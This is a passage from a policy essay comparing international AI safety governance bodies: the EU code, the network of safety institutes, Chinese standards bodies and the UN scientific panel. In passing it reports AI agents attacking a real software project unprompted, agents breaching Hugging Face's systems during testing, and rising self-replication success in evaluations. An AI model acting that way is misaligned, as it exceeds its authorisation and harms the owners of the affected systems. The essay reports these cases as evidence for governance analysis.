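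- Success in simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.
- Non-experts with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet.

These results do not show how likely a catastrophe is. A workable procedure is only one step towards a biological weapon, and by late 2025 UK AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate themselves. But the institute has since watched an agent attack a real software project without being instructed to, which makes loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation.

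Defenders can also argue that some harms cannot be undone. An employer can stop using a biased hiring program and compensate the applicants it rejected, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the code, speed and irreversibility are among the features that make a risk more serious. A regulator with few staff may reasonably start with the dangers it could not correct afterwards.

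This is a good reason to require companies to assess the four risks, but it does little to justify leaving out discrimination. Evaluators can measure both bias and hacking ability, and the first draft required companies to assess both. UK AISI has published little comparable evidence on discrimination since ministers removed bias from its remit, so its results cannot show which harms are greater.

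## Which countries are represented

The experts who chose the EU code's four compulsory risks worked in Europe and North America. The models that the code covers have users almost everywhere, and a developer is unlikely to build separate safeguards for countries such as Kenya or Peru. The code will therefore affect people whose governments had little part in writing it.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

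A rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have preferred a different one. The reason can be:

- participation, because the people whom the rule affects, or their representatives, had a say in it;
- procedure, because the decision-makers followed fair and open steps, such as publishing drafts and answering objections;
- results, because the rule works.

Political scientists distinguish between input, throughput and output legitimacy, which come from participation, procedure and results respectively. Expert bodies usually rely on results. Nobody votes for the NIST scientists who maintain the US kilogram standard, but shoppers accept the unit because different scales give the same reading.

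Good results are enough to justify an expert body's rule when everyone wants the same thing from the rule and can check whether it works. The Network's advice to hold back some test questions for the final score meets both conditions, so a country that had no part in writing it loses little. But a government cannot use a test to decide how many lost jobs to accept in return for cheaper medical advice. People disagree about what a good result would be on such questions, so an expert body also needs participation or a fair procedure.

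Leaving people out can also make the results worse. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, cites research on Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with at least seven million speakers. Patients who had received intravenous antibiotics were told through machine translation that they had received "intravenous insecticides". A medical chatbot could pass every test in English and still make that mistake in Tigrinya, and evaluators are more likely to look for it if one of them speaks the language.

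### The Network's members and missing members

The Network's ten members represent about 1.2 billion people, roughly a seventh of the world's population. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East.

China is the most important country absent from the Network, so any testing method the Network agrees on has no Chinese endorsement. Yet many of the models people will want to test are Chinese. The UN panel reports that Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from the rest of the world.

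The membership grew out of the Seoul summit. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who could join, and that Germany and Italy took part only through the EU.

### What membership costs

The Network does not publish how much staff time membership requires, but its joint tests allow a rough estimate. In the 2025 language exercise, testers gave two models up to 699 prompts in each language, producing up to about 1,400 replies. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each reply, one language would take up to about 117 hours, or three working weeks.

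Computing need not cost much either. Running all 119 puzzles from the cyber security exercise ten times on one model, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 3 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an institute would pay about $3,000. The most capable models cost more per token and need larger token budgets, so a serious test of one could cost many times as much.

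Most governments could afford to take part on this scale. The main expense is a permanent team like UK AISI's, with more than 100 specialists who can design tests, question other members' methods and examine the newest models. Full members would also need strong cyber security to see sensitive results, and governments cannot simply buy access to unreleased models. A poor country can therefore afford to join an exercise but still have little influence on its design, as critics said was the case for Kenya.

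Adan and colleagues suggest joint funding for members that lack resources. They think it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join, and mention regional institutes as an alternative.

### The proposal for an African AI safety institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for a regional AI safety institute. It found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa, and only 26.8% of the African states in the data it used showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. It also proposes a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union-level forum.

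They give several reasons for a separate institute:

- AI-generated falsehoods can inflame ethnic conflict, as they report happened in Kenya's 2022 election and during the Tigray war in Ethiopia.
- African countries depend on American and Chinese companies for cloud computing and models, which limits their control over both.
- Influential states concentrate on the technical side of AI safety and may overlook job losses and other social effects.

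The language tests are probably the strongest part of the case. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe replies more readily in languages with little training data, and that a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language. An evaluator in London might not think to test whether a chatbot that refuses to write an English email imitating a bank would still write a Kiswahili text message that tricks someone into "returning" a mobile payment they never received.

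Other parts of the plan would be harder for a testing institute to carry out. It could measure how often a model helps with fraud, but not how many clerks will lose their jobs. It would also have difficulty staying independent. Segun and colleagues warn that African governments with a record of suppressing opposition could misuse facial recognition, and an institute under the African Union would answer to some of those governments. Its findings would need the same legal protection as those of Germany's planned institute.

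The idea has since appeared in the UN panel's July 2026 report, which says that building national and regional safety institutes may help countries develop expertise. Tegawendé Bissyandé, who co-wrote the African proposal, is a member of the panel and could have introduced the idea during drafting. But *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, a workshop summary by Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), had already raised regional institutes in July 2024, so the panel would quite possibly have mentioned them without Bissyandé.

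### How China's institutes take part

China does most of its international standards work through two institutes under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the national committee that prepares Chinese positions for SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. CESI hosted SC 42's first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018. China also led the work on ISO/IEC 5392, a 2024 standard on organising human knowledge so that software can use it. CESI has a more direct link to its country's vote than NIST does, because a government agency holds China's vote while a private organisation holds America's.

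The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. The ITU's members are governments, but companies can help draft the standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy. An ITU standard can therefore become policy in countries that sent no experts to discuss it.

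At an ITU summit in July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The initiative overlaps in purpose with the Network but is open to organisations that the Network leaves out.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese organisation to talk to, but it is not a member of the Network.

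China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which speakers noted that no Western and few African countries had signed, and called the organisation more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers were anonymous and their forum is run from Western think tanks, so their view deserves some caution. The speakers also doubted Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI, because it lacked a public framework or roadmap.

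The table applies the same tests to the Chinese bodies as to NIST.

| Body | Access to drafting | Public evidence of influence on a rule | Independence from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Strong: contributes to 15 standards projects | Limited for SC 42's early standards; clearer for the Network's guidance | Low |
| CESI | Strong: prepares national positions and supplies experts | Chinese leadership of ISO/IEC 5392, but no public comparison of drafts | Low |
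| CAICT | Good at the ITU | None yet from the 2026 initiative | Low |
| CnAISDA | Weak: outside the Network | None documented | Unclear: a coalition that includes state bodies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its members could write their own texts | None yet | None, since governments are its members |

On this evidence, CESI's position resembles NIST's. Both have good access to the same committee and answer to governments that want to lead in AI, and ISO's private ballots hide much of what outsiders would need to know about either. Someone who distrusts a Chinese proposal because a ministry directs its authors should be equally wary of one from the US centre, but it is better to check the proposal itself in both cases.

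China is not in the Network, but its rules still contain Western-backed ideas. According to participants in the same discussion, Chinese AI law uses the three categories of the British-backed *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Segun and colleagues use the same categories for Africa, but apply them to African concerns such as ethnic violence and state surveillance. Both cases suggest that categories can spread well beyond the countries that funded them, and that those who adopt them can change what they cover.

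### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN panel tries to give every region a place. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. It cannot set rules and does not test models itself.

An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* explains that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General Guterres then put forward a single list of 40 names, with no more than two from any country.

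In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against the list. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions.

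Eight of the 40 members come from African countries and two from China, so the panel is much more representative than the Network. But nationality is an imperfect guide to representation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* shows that the members from Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all work at universities in Europe or North America. They may know their home countries well and be freer to criticise their governments, but they do not bring experience of running a laboratory there. Kenya, the Network's only African member, has no national on the panel.

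#### Links to states, companies and donors

Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from governments, but many have official ties. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Leslie Teo for AI Singapore, a national research programme. Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which has the backing of a Chinese provincial government. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to Li (2026) in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*. Three members are research partners in a development programme run by Canadian and British public bodies, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*.

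National institutes can therefore have their people on the panel, though they have no formal seats. The panel also includes four members who work mainly for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel. Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed both. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review and annotate the panel's annual report. The final resolution left the panel to devise most of its own procedures.

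The panel's main weakness is how little it has disclosed about its funding and procedure. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The panel also had not published its members' declarations of interests or explained how it chose priorities and handled disagreement. The paper did not treat these gaps as evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel can claim broader participation than the Network, but its procedure is not yet much more open.

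### What the panel's first report has changed

The panel presented its report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. For comparison, the report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had no part in major discussions of AI governance.

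The report has not changed any binding rule, but there are signs that it influenced the Dialogue's summary. The report argues that countries are divided by their capacity to shape AI as well as their access to it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the co-chairs' summary, which uses similar wording in calling for building "capacity, not access alone". The panel also had access to the Dialogue. But governments had already ranked capacity-building as their first priority in consultations before the meeting, so the summary would probably have emphasised it anyway.

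Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought instead that the report had extended the UN's account of AI from capacity-building into safety and security. This claim is more interesting because most governments had prioritized something else. However, safety was one of the four themes on the Dialogue's agenda, and the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

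The report also calls existing forums, including the Network, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and describes a permanent UN platform as a promising option. This may be right, but a panel that the UN created and supports has an institutional interest in that conclusion.

### Small groups or wide membership

The Network took about seven months to turn its San Diego discussions into guidance, although supporters of small groups expect them to work faster. The UN panel produced its first report within four months of its first meeting. On 21 September it then published a brief, announced as *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on a breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The breach was public by late July.

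The comparison makes the panel look better than it should, because the panel summarises evidence and does not have to agree on a testing method. Oweke adds that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Still, 40 people from every region can evidently work quickly. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, partly because governments review its drafts and approve the summaries. Government approval may slow a body down more than having experts from many countries does.

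Secrecy is a better reason to keep a group small. If UK AISI found that a model could explain how to make a virus more contagious, sending the details to 193 governments would be reckless. Adan and colleagues also warn that companies may refuse to let an institute test their models if they expect it to share the results widely. They suggest sharing the most sensitive methods only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence.

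That argument supports a smaller group than the Network, which includes countries without such ties to one another. Even close allies do not always share. The White House, for example, asked companies to withhold models from British testers. Secrecy cannot explain why outsiders had no formal way to comment on the Network's July guidance, because the Network published the whole document.

Wider membership would help the Network cover more languages and kinds of harm and, if China joined, draw on experience with many of the leading models. It would also bring in rivalries and different priorities. Governments that care most about building their own AI industries might steer the Network away from testing dangerous capabilities, and some members might stop sharing their best work.

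Adan and colleagues propose a compromise in which core members vote, associates join working groups, and others observe. Chinese universities or individual researchers could take part as associates or observers even if the Chinese government did not. But core membership would require an established safety institute or an equivalent national body. If this requirement were applied strictly, Kenya could lose its place among the decision-makers, leaving Africa without a vote. A regional institute could fill that place if it had funding.

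Different tasks also need different groups. A few trusted institutes can exchange dangerous findings, while a much larger group comments on methods that the Network intends to publish. The Network's planned work on AI agents would be a good place to start. The Network could release a draft, invite comments from CESI, African researchers and anyone else, and explain which suggestions it rejected. The present members would still decide, but other countries could point out a missing language or a faulty test before regulators relied on the result.
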